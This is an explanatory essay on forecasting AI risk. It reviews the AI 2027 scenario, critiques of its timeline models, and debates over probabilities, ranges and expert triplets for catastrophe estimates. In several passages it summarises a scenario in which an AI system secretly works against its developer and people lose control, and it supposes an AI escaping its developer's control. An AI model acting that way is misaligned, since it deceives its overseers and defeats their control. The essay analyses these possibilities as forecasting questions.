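Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Of 100 possible futures, 80 include the first step, 64 include the first two, and only about 17 include all eight. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when each step seems likely.

Leaving out the words "given the earlier ones" leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance if the previous step happened, but only 20 per cent if it did not. The second step then has an overall chance of 68 per cent, the third 61 per cent, and the eighth about 51 per cent. A sceptic who multiplies these overall chances gets 1.4 per cent for the whole story, when the correct answer is still 17 per cent.

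Even a correct estimate of a scenario's probability covers only one route to its outcome, so the outcome may be likely even if the scenario is not. For example, AI could cause mass unemployment without any of the loan defaults in the Citrini scenario. If five independent routes each have a 17 per cent chance of leading to the same outcome, the chance that all five fail is 0.83 to the power of five, or about 40 per cent, which makes the outcome about 60 per cent likely.

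Routes to the same outcome in AI are rarely independent, since most require very capable systems. If the five routes share the first of their eight steps, the outcome is 55 per cent likely. If they share the first four, it is 38 per cent likely, and if they share all eight, they are a single route and it is 17 per cent likely. Anyone who objects to a detail in a scenario should therefore ask whether the objection rules out every route to the outcome or only the one in the scenario.

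### The claims in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a good scenario to test because it includes many numbers and dates. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a "detailed fictional scenario", but Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted people to be able to judge years later who had been right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the team, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific possibility is valuable even if it is unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another team member, suggests treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that description, there is about a 20 per cent chance that AI develops at least as fast as in the story, and a much smaller chance that the rest of the plot comes true as well.

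The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI systems to speed up its research. By autumn 2027 its most capable system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. Staff find suspicious signs but no proof, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending the company keeps using it and people lose control of AI. In the other the company slows down and people keep control.

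The table compares five of the claims with outcomes reported in the AI Futures Project's own reviews, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) starts at 72% | Measured | 72% |
| The score reaches 85% by mid-2025 | Extrapolated | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18bn in 2025 | Extrapolated | About $20bn |
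| China starts to merge its AI research under state control in mid-2026 | Invented | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| An AI system works against its developer in 2027 | Invented | Not yet known |

Kokotajlo and colleagues draw a similar line. They call their forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After 2026, the story depends on how much AI accelerates AI research. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a system that can do all AI research in August, and superintelligence in December.

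A commenter on Interconnects who thinks such an acceleration is likely suggests that people without AI's help might need about five years to get from the superhuman coder to a system that can do all AI research. In the story this takes five months, so research has to go 12 times as fast on average. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described, so a year of the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

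The next table gives estimates for the chain of events that leads to the bad ending. All its numbers are invented, including the ranges, which represent how far informed people might disagree.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Credence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the coding for AI research by the end of 2027 | 50% | 20–80% |
| Within another year, AI can do all AI research | 50% | 20–80% |
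| The resulting systems have goals their developers did not intend | 40% | 5–90% |
| Developers keep using them despite warning signs | 50% | 25–75% |
| People lose control | 50% | 25–75% |

Multiplying the credences gives 2.5 per cent. Halving any of them halves the result, and the step with the widest proportional range affects it most. Here that is the third step, about the systems' goals. A credence of 5 per cent in that step reduces the total to 0.3 per cent, and one of 90 per cent raises it to 5.6 per cent. An objection to the dates does not count against the ending. Someone who thinks the dates are far too early, but expects both of the first two steps to happen eventually, might give each of them 90 per cent with no deadline, which raises the chance of the ending to about 8 per cent.

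### The timeline model and its critics

The best-known technical criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its dates. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the models behind the forecast extended METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to the length that would indicate a superhuman coder. The model gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. titotal thought the evidence for this curve was weak, and showed that the curve made the forecast depend very little on the time horizons METR had measured.

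The reason is that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the next ones take 0.9T, 0.81T, 0.729T and so on, and the total for all of them is only 10T. With a first doubling of five months, chosen for illustration, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months wherever it started. The table shows how long it would take to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

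| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |

Starting with a time horizon 60 times shorter delays the result by about 30 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only seven months if it shrinks. The assumed shape of the curve therefore matters more than today's measurement.

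titotal also found that a graph the team had shared did not match its model. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, including the one about the graph, but defended the idea that doublings could speed up. An AI system that can manage a task of several months may need few new skills for one twice as long. He had also never taken the model's date as his own forecast. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes that nobody had found yet. In August 2026 he wrote that the later date looked more accurate.

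Some of the inputs are personal judgements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Since he assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months, this change alone makes his forecast date for automated coding about six months earlier.

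By August 2026 the team agreed that the time horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough. The team now prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 and expected it to reach 20 when AI could replace the engineers. In the simplest version of the method, the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 as the date when AI could replace the engineers.

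The new method depends heavily on the current uplift, which is also uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and METR thought the study's results were biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would move it to September 2027.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared AI with biological brains, shows how much one such input can distort the result. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong, Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computing power, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, 30 per cent a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200 per cent to a 243-fold one.

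### A rival story

Naam provides material for a rival scenario to *AI 2027*, in which AI keeps doing better on tests and developers earn more from it, but progress doesn't suddenly accelerate because research inside AI companies is mostly messy work at which AI improves slowly. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI could complete.

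A hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, so if AI's performance on real tasks doubled every four months, it would close the gap in a little over two years. The rival story therefore depends on his further claim that OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly on real work between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continued for another year, it would be strong evidence against a fast acceleration, but so far the data cover only four months at one company.

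Writing a rival story also helps counter the effect Carroll found. Explaining why an event might turn out a certain way normally makes that outcome seem more likely. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that this effect was weaker among people who also explained a different outcome.

An observation helps a reader choose between two stories only if it is more likely in one than in the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the leading AI company to reach $55 billion in annualised revenue by 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives their fast story a 20 per cent chance, and thinks revenue that high has a 70 per cent chance if the fast story is right and 60 per cent if the slow one is. Seeing that revenue should raise her probability for the fast story only to about 23 per cent. The scenario also has AI making software research 1.9 times as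 fast by the end of 2026. If she gives that a 50 per cent chance in the fast story and 10 per cent in the slow one, seeing it on its own should raise her probability from 20 per cent to about 56.

### The team grades itself

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

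The result depends on how the team averaged its scores. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the team first combined predictions on the same subject and then averaged the subjects. This gave 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace. Treating all 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after publication. If all of its events unfolded at 84 per cent of the predicted pace, superintelligence would arrive in June 2028. At 58 per cent, it would arrive in November 2029.

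By the summer of 2026, the team's estimate was about 75 per cent. Events may have caught up with the scenario, but the team had also changed what it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench score that had come in far too low, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when measuring current progress, but it means that the change from 65 to 75 per cent is not a pure measure of acceleration.

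The team also chose the measures and estimated some of the results itself. One of its lowest scores, 17 per cent, was for how much AI speeds up software research. In reply to a challenge on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland said the score was low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario came out. Such a score combines errors about the starting point and the pace.

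Outside reviewers face similar choices. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader compared the benchmark predictions with results after six months, and had to treat two versions of a computer-use test as interchangeable. One AI agent beat the score predicted for August 2025, but not until 3 October. A strict grader would call that a miss, while someone measuring the pace of progress would call it a delay of a few weeks.

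Although the team graded its own predictions, it acknowledged that China had not reorganised its AI research as predicted and that its biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI. But the grades mostly cover the part of the story that extrapolates trends. As another commenter on LessWrong pointed out, the ending depends on claims about whether AI systems will have the goals their developers intend, and nobody can yet grade those claims.

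In November 2026 one measure moved ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its usual rate without AI's help, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4 per cent. They now all think AI will probably be able to do all AI research in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's earlier median forecast was about 2030.

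How far someone should move their forecast depends on how much they trust it and the new evidence. If METR would report such an effect 60 per cent of the time when it was real and 10 per cent when it was not (invented figures), someone who started at 4 per cent should move to 20 per cent after seeing the report. The team moved much further because it concluded that its model had been wrong, though it could not establish why. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi considered the same evidence and put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

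Other measures were less favourable to the scenario. A version of the team's original model that matched the scenario's pace implied an 80 per cent time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours in May. The team had warned that the evidence by the end of 2026 would probably not settle whether the acceleration would begin in 2027.

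### Scenarios that claim no likelihood

Some scenarios are not forecasts. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (RAND, 2025) describes eight possible futures with AGI, which differ in how centralised its development is and who gains power from it. In some the United States gains, in others its rivals do, and in one AGI systems take over. The report does not give them probabilities, and it would be a mistake to assume that each has a one in eight chance.

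A government can use such a set to look for gaps in its plans. Suppose officials find that in six of the eight futures they would need a reliable way to contact AI companies during an emergency, and that they don't have one. That is a good reason to look into it, but it does not mean there is a 75 per cent chance that they will need one, because different writers might have produced a set in which only two futures required one. The set may also leave out the future that happens. Computers can generate thousands of futures, but they still vary only the factors that someone chose to include.

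In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, people play senior American officials in a crisis. The games follow a format RAND developed in the 1990s, in which players dealt with an imagined future crisis and then returned to the present to discuss how to prepare for it. In the game described in *Infinite Potential* (2025), officials must respond to a major cyberattack before they know whether people or AI agents are behind it. The players' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they held responsible, which suggests that governments should work out in advance how to trace such an attack.

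Games can show what officials don't know and where their powers are unclear, but not how an AI system would behave, because the designers decide that. If players ordered a data centre to shut down in nine games out of ten, the 90 per cent would measure how those players reacted to that script, and real officials might act differently with lives and careers at stake. The roughly 25 tabletop exercises that Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on for *AI 2027* may have helped them imagine how a government would react to Agent-4, but were not evidence that a system like Agent-4 would deceive its developers.

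A scenario affects what readers expect even if they are told it is not a forecast. Carroll's participants knew they were only imagining an election result, but imagining it still changed their predictions. An official who plays one game about rogue AI agents may come away thinking such an attack is more likely than before, so it is better to play several games in which the crisis has different causes, and to write down an estimate of the likelihood of such an attack before the first game.

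## Stating uncertainty: probabilities, ranges and admitted ignorance

An official asked for the probability of an attack by rogue AI agents might give a single number, such as 5 per cent, or a range, such as 1 to 20 per cent, or say that she does not know. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for about a century over which answer is right when there is little evidence.

### The case for always giving a number

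In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that people's choices reveal their credences. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI does most of a certain bank's programming by 2030, and nothing otherwise. If a manager would buy the ticket for anything up to $60 and sell it for anything above that, her credence is 60 per cent, even if she has never put a number on it.

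Ramsey also gave a reason why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose the manager has a credence of 60 per cent that AI will do most of the programming and also 60 per cent that it won't. She would then pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does, and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will win, so she would spend $120 to get back $100. If both credences were 40 per cent, she would sell the two tickets for a total of $80 and have to pay out $100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. She can avoid one here only if her two credences add up to 100 per cent.

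The American statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar conclusion in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions that reasonable preferences should meet, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if she gave each event a single probability and picked the option with the best probability-weighted average result. One condition, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them.

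These arguments require only that people be consistent. Someone who gives human extinction a 1 per cent chance and survival 99 per cent passes Ramsey's test, and so does someone who reverses the numbers. Ramsey's argument also assumes that everyone has one price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket, but a bookmaker cannot exploit someone who declines to do either.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more practical case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). People are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 or to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but percentages can show how much these chances differ. He also denies that giving a number implies knowing a lot. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which side it favours, should give heads the same 50 per cent chance as for a fair coin. In Alexander's view, a probability describes the balance between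 outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

Asking someone about their estimate is easy in a conversation, but harder when the number reaches a government through the news. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite her example, would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower.

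### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem reasonable but do not fit any single set of probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler, 2014) uses a version of his example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the tickets pay as follows.

| Ticket | Red | Yellow | Black |
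|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or black | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Yellow or black | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose the red ticket over the yellow one, but choose "yellow or black" over "red or black". The first choice implies that they consider red more likely than yellow, while the second implies the opposite, because black adds the same chance of winning to both tickets. Together, the choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

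People seem to prefer known chances to unknown ones. A hospital may be acting on this preference if it chooses an AI tool with a measured error rate of 10 per cent over an untested one whose rate might be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent.

A defender of Savage can reply that such choices are mistakes that cost money. Suppose a woman holds the yellow ticket and the "red or black" ticket, which together pay exactly $100 whatever colour is drawn. She pays $1 to exchange yellow for red, and another $1 to exchange "red or black" for "yellow or black". Her new tickets also pay exactly $100 together, so she has spent $2 for nothing. But she loses the money only because she judged each exchange separately. If she had considered all her tickets together, she could have kept her preference for known chances and declined to pay.

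### Equal shares of what?

People with no evidence often assign equal probability to each possibility, a rule known as the principle of indifference. Alexander applies it to AI, saying that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50 per cent.

When people assign equal probabilities because they have no reason to favour any possibility, the result depends on how they divide the possibilities. If they consider only whether or not AI will cause human extinction, extinction gets 50 per cent. If they consider extinction, a lesser catastrophe and no catastrophe, extinction gets 33 per cent, even though they have no new evidence.

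The same problem affects quantities. Chandler points out that someone who knows nothing about a quantity X also knows nothing about 1/X, but cannot spread her credence evenly over both. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI's time horizon doubles every 3 to 12 months, and wants the probability that it doubles in less than 6 months. If she spreads her credence evenly over the number of months, the probability is 3/9, or 33 per cent. The same range is also 1 to 4 doublings a year, and doubling in less than 6 months means more than 2 doublings a year. If she spreads her credence evenly over the number of doublings a year, the probability is 2/3, or 67 per cent.

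Alexander replies that nobody has zero knowledge about AI. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, though AI is probably more dangerous than a minor invention. This avoids the 50 per cent estimate, but the forecaster still has to decide which past cases to start from and how far to adjust the probability they suggest.

### The spread of extinction estimates

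Estimates of the risk of human extinction vary widely. The figures for the 2022 tournament come from Narayanan and Kapoor. Those for a 2024 study of 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the rest come from Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Median 0.38%, middle half from nearly 0 to 1% |
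| AI experts in the same tournament | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25 to 12% |
| Sceptical group in the 2024 study | 0.12% |
| Concerned group in the 2024 study | 20% |
| AI researchers in surveys | Mean of about 14% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | 0% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | About 95–100% |

These people were not all estimating the same thing. Participants in the tournament estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while those in the 2024 study estimated the chance of existential catastrophe by the same date, which can also mean a permanent collapse that some people survive. But differences in wording cannot easily explain why the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts, who answered the same question and spent months trying to persuade each other, still disagreed so widely.

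Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these numbers are too unreliable to guide public policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or her own judgement.

An insurer's estimate of the risk of car accidents might change by 20 per cent if it used different past cases, which is good enough for its purposes. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class, or set of similar past cases, that is as reliable. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

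An estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity can depend heavily on which past cases a forecaster compares it to, as this example with invented counts shows. A common rule of thumb adds one to the number of times something has happened, then divides by the number of cases plus two. If none of 1,000 major inventions has wiped out humanity, the rule gives 1/1,002, or 0.1 per cent. If 4 of 12 species died out after meeting a more intelligent one, it gives 5/14, or 36 per cent. The forecaster has to decide whether AI is more like a major invention or a more intelligent species before she can use either number. *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's point that this problem also affects people who say they are only expressing a personal degree of belief.

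Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Researchers have used physics and nuclear test data to estimate the smallest impact that would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasts that compare AI with the human brain, like Cotra's, do not address whether people would lose control of AI.

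That leaves judgement, and a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is very weak evidence about the accuracy of her estimates of such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify restricting what people may do, because a government owes its citizens an explanation. They don't object to the forecasts as research or as a guide for companies. The choice of estimate can also make an enormous difference. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 per cent chance means 800,000.

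### What the defenders of numbers deny

Alexander argues that people can give a probability without a well-understood process or much information. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay came out several months after his, largely agree, but they doubt that anyone has probabilities good enough for policy.

Other defenders of forecasting accept that extinction has no reference class, but argue that a number can be useful to policymakers without one. They say numbers help people find out where they disagree and what would change their minds. In the invented example below, two people are asked about extinction and about an event they might see sooner, an AI system escaping its developer's control for a month at some point before 2030.

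| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in extinction today | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of an escape by 2030 | 5% | 80% |
| Credence in extinction after an escape | 10% | 22% |
| Credence in extinction if none happens | 0.5% | 12% |

The last row follows from the others because, to be consistent, each person's credence today must equal the average of their two later credences, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Anna's and Ben's estimates differ by a factor of 20 now, but would differ by a factor of about two after an escape. If there was no escape, Ben's estimate would fall by 8 points, and Anna could remind him that he had thought an escape likely.

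*Not Even Wrong* claims that no observation could settle whether someone like Anna or someone like Ben is right. That is true of extinction itself, but the example shows that observations can still favor one person's view over the other's. It doesn't show that either starting number was any good. A government could use Anna's and Ben's answers to decide what to monitor, but it would be unwise to use either number to calculate how much to spend.

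Doubts about risk estimates also apply to claims made by people who want governments to do less. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it.

### Giving a range

Many philosophers and statisticians think a person with unclear evidence should have an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Elga (2010) rejects this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives an example of its appeal. A stranger on the street takes a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the probability that toothpaste comes next should be 54 per cent and not 18 or 91. Giving a range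 such as 10 to 80 per cent seems more honest.

Ranges also deal with the earlier puzzles. The forecaster who does not know how to measure the speed of doubling can keep both her answers by giving a range of 33 to 67 per cent. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of yellow runs from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each ticket by its lowest possible average payout would value the red ticket at $33 and the yellow one at nothing. She would value "red or black" at $33 and "yellow or black" at $67, so she would choose red from the first pair and "yellow or black" from the second, as most people do.

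A probability range of 0 to 100 per cent is useless, because evidence cannot change it. Suppose a forecaster receives evidence that triples the odds of a claim. A range of 1 to 50 per cent would become 3 to 75 per cent, but a range of 0 to 100 per cent would stay the same. She therefore has to exclude some probabilities at the start, and it is seldom obvious where to set the limits.

Elga's objection concerns how people use their ranges. Suppose someone's credence that AGI will exist by 2040 is 10 to 80 per cent. She knows she will be offered bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B.

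| | AGI by 2040 | No AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person with one exact credence never refuses both, because she takes bet A if her credence is below 60 per cent and bet B if it is above 40 per cent, and every credence meets at least one of these conditions. For the person with the range, the average result of bet A runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If she can therefore rationally refuse either bet, she can rationally refuse both and give up a certain $5.

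Elga examines several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. The bettor could act as if her credence were 45 per cent, the middle of her range, but then she would value a $100 ticket on AGI at exactly $45, which would make the range pointless. She could raise her credence after refusing bet A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about AGI. She could also plan to accept bet B whenever she refuses bet A, but the refusal doesn't change what she could win or lose on bet B, which is all that matters if she cares only about money.

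Several philosophers have replied that she can avoid the mistake by looking ahead. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option with the best minimum average result. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, shows how this works:

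- If she has accepted bet A, accepting bet B as well guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves her with a minimum of −$5. She will accept.
- If she has refused bet A, accepting bet B has a minimum of −$7.50, while refusing it leaves her with nothing lost. She will refuse.

So when she decides about bet A, she is choosing between taking both bets and taking neither. She takes both and wins $5, although she would have refused either bet on its own.

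Mahtani doubts that this reply successfully defends ranges. It requires people with imprecise credences to predict their own next choice, and she thinks such people bet unpredictably. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that they will accept bet B after accepting bet A. The minimum average result of accepting bet A is then 0.4 × $5 − 0.6 × $5, a loss of $1, so they may refuse bet A after all.

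The dispute is about perfectly rational people facing a series of bets, and it matters less for someone who only has to report what she knows. An adviser can tell a minister that the evidence supports any probability from 10 to 80 per cent, and the minister can still make consistent decisions by considering related choices together. If the adviser says only "45 per cent", the minister cannot work out the range.

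A single number may also not show how the adviser arrived at it. Suppose she thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 per cent. The median is 0.1 per cent, but the mean is 3.4 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the usual scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean, even though the median may be closer to what people think of as a forecaster's true belief.

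### Certain, certain not, and ignorant

A range of probabilities does not show how much evidence there is on each side. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance, written [C, N, I].

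Lohn explains this with a die that has one side with a star, two blank sides and three hidden sides. The triplet [C, N, I] for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calls C the Belief that a star will come up, here 1/6. Plausibility is everything the evidence doesn't rule out, or C + I, here 4/6. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with C/(C + N), which gives 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides.

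Two experts can have very different evidence and still give the same probability.

| Triplet | Probability, C/(C + N) | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25/1 = 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001/0.004 = 25% | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The expert with the upper triplet thinks she has all the evidence she needs, and that most of it counts against a catastrophe. The expert with the lower triplet has almost no evidence either way, so she can rule out very little. A minister might respond to the second expert by paying for more research, which would be pointless if the first expert were right.

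People may also disagree less than their probabilities suggest. Lohn gives the 2024 study's estimates as 25 per cent for the concerned group and 0.1 per cent for the sceptics, though the study's abstract gives 20 and 0.12 per cent. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against one. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. The reasons they gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

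The conversion formula can mislead. For someone with complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it gives 0/0, which is undefined, whereas Alexander would say 50 per cent. For an expert with weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against, [0.2, 0, 0.8], it gives 100 per cent, although she is only 20 per cent certain. Reporting the whole triplet is therefore better.

### Combining two experts

Suppose two experts both put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent. When questioned further, the first says she is 20 per cent certain that it will happen and ignorant about the rest. Her triplet, which lists certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, is [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The second is 20 per cent certain that it will happen and 80 per cent certain that it won't, but an analyst trusts him only 30 per cent. The analyst therefore multiplies his certainties by 0.3 and treats the remainder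 as ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, combines independent experts by multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

| | He: catastrophe (0.06) | He: none (0.24) | He: ignorant (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She: catastrophe (0.2) | 0.012, catastrophe | 0.048, conflict | 0.14, catastrophe |
| She: ignorant (0.8) | 0.048, catastrophe | 0.192, none | 0.56, ignorance |

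Where one expert is certain of an outcome and the other is ignorant, the entry counts toward that outcome. The entries for catastrophe add up to 0.2. Dempster's rule then discards the conflict of 0.048 and divides everything else by 0.952, so that the total is 1 again. The result is about [0.21, 0.20, 0.59], which gives catastrophe a Belief of 0.21 and a Plausibility of 0.80. Yager's rule, which Lohn also explains, instead adds the conflict to ignorance and gives about [0.20, 0.19, 0.61]. The difference is small because the experts hardly contradict each other.

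Dempster's rule can give an absurd answer when experts strongly contradict each other. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining the same patient. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis, the other is 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1 per cent. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the rule multiplies their probabilities for it to get 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. It then discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides by the 0.0001 that remains. This makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

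Allowing for mistakes by the doctors removes most of the absurdity. If an analyst trusts each doctor only 90 per cent, Dempster's rule assigns about 47 per cent each to meningitis and concussion, 1 per cent to a tumour and 5 per cent to ignorance. Standard probability theory has the same weakness, since Bayes' theorem gives the same answers as Dempster's rule when nobody admits any ignorance.

The assumption that experts are independent is a greater problem for AI. If ten experts each have the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8], the rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. That might make sense if each had found separate evidence, but if all ten had read the same essay, the right answer would still be about 20 per cent. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between their assessments.

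Lohn accepts that triplets are also attempts to quantify what nobody knows, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice estimating. Triplets may be most useful for the questions they make people ask. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against it.

### How people misread a headline date

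Forecasts of AGI show how reducing an answer to one number loses information. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI, and the median expert's date was 2050. That median alone doesn't show that experts think AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050.

The institute had asked two questions. The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 per cent. The second was when this would happen, assuming it did happen before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

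| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily over that period.

This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50, 80 and 95 per cent. They put the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50, 20 and 90 per cent respectively. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives chances by 2050 of 25, 16 and about 86 per cent, with a median of 25. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

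The date would also be earlier under a less demanding definition of AGI. This one requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

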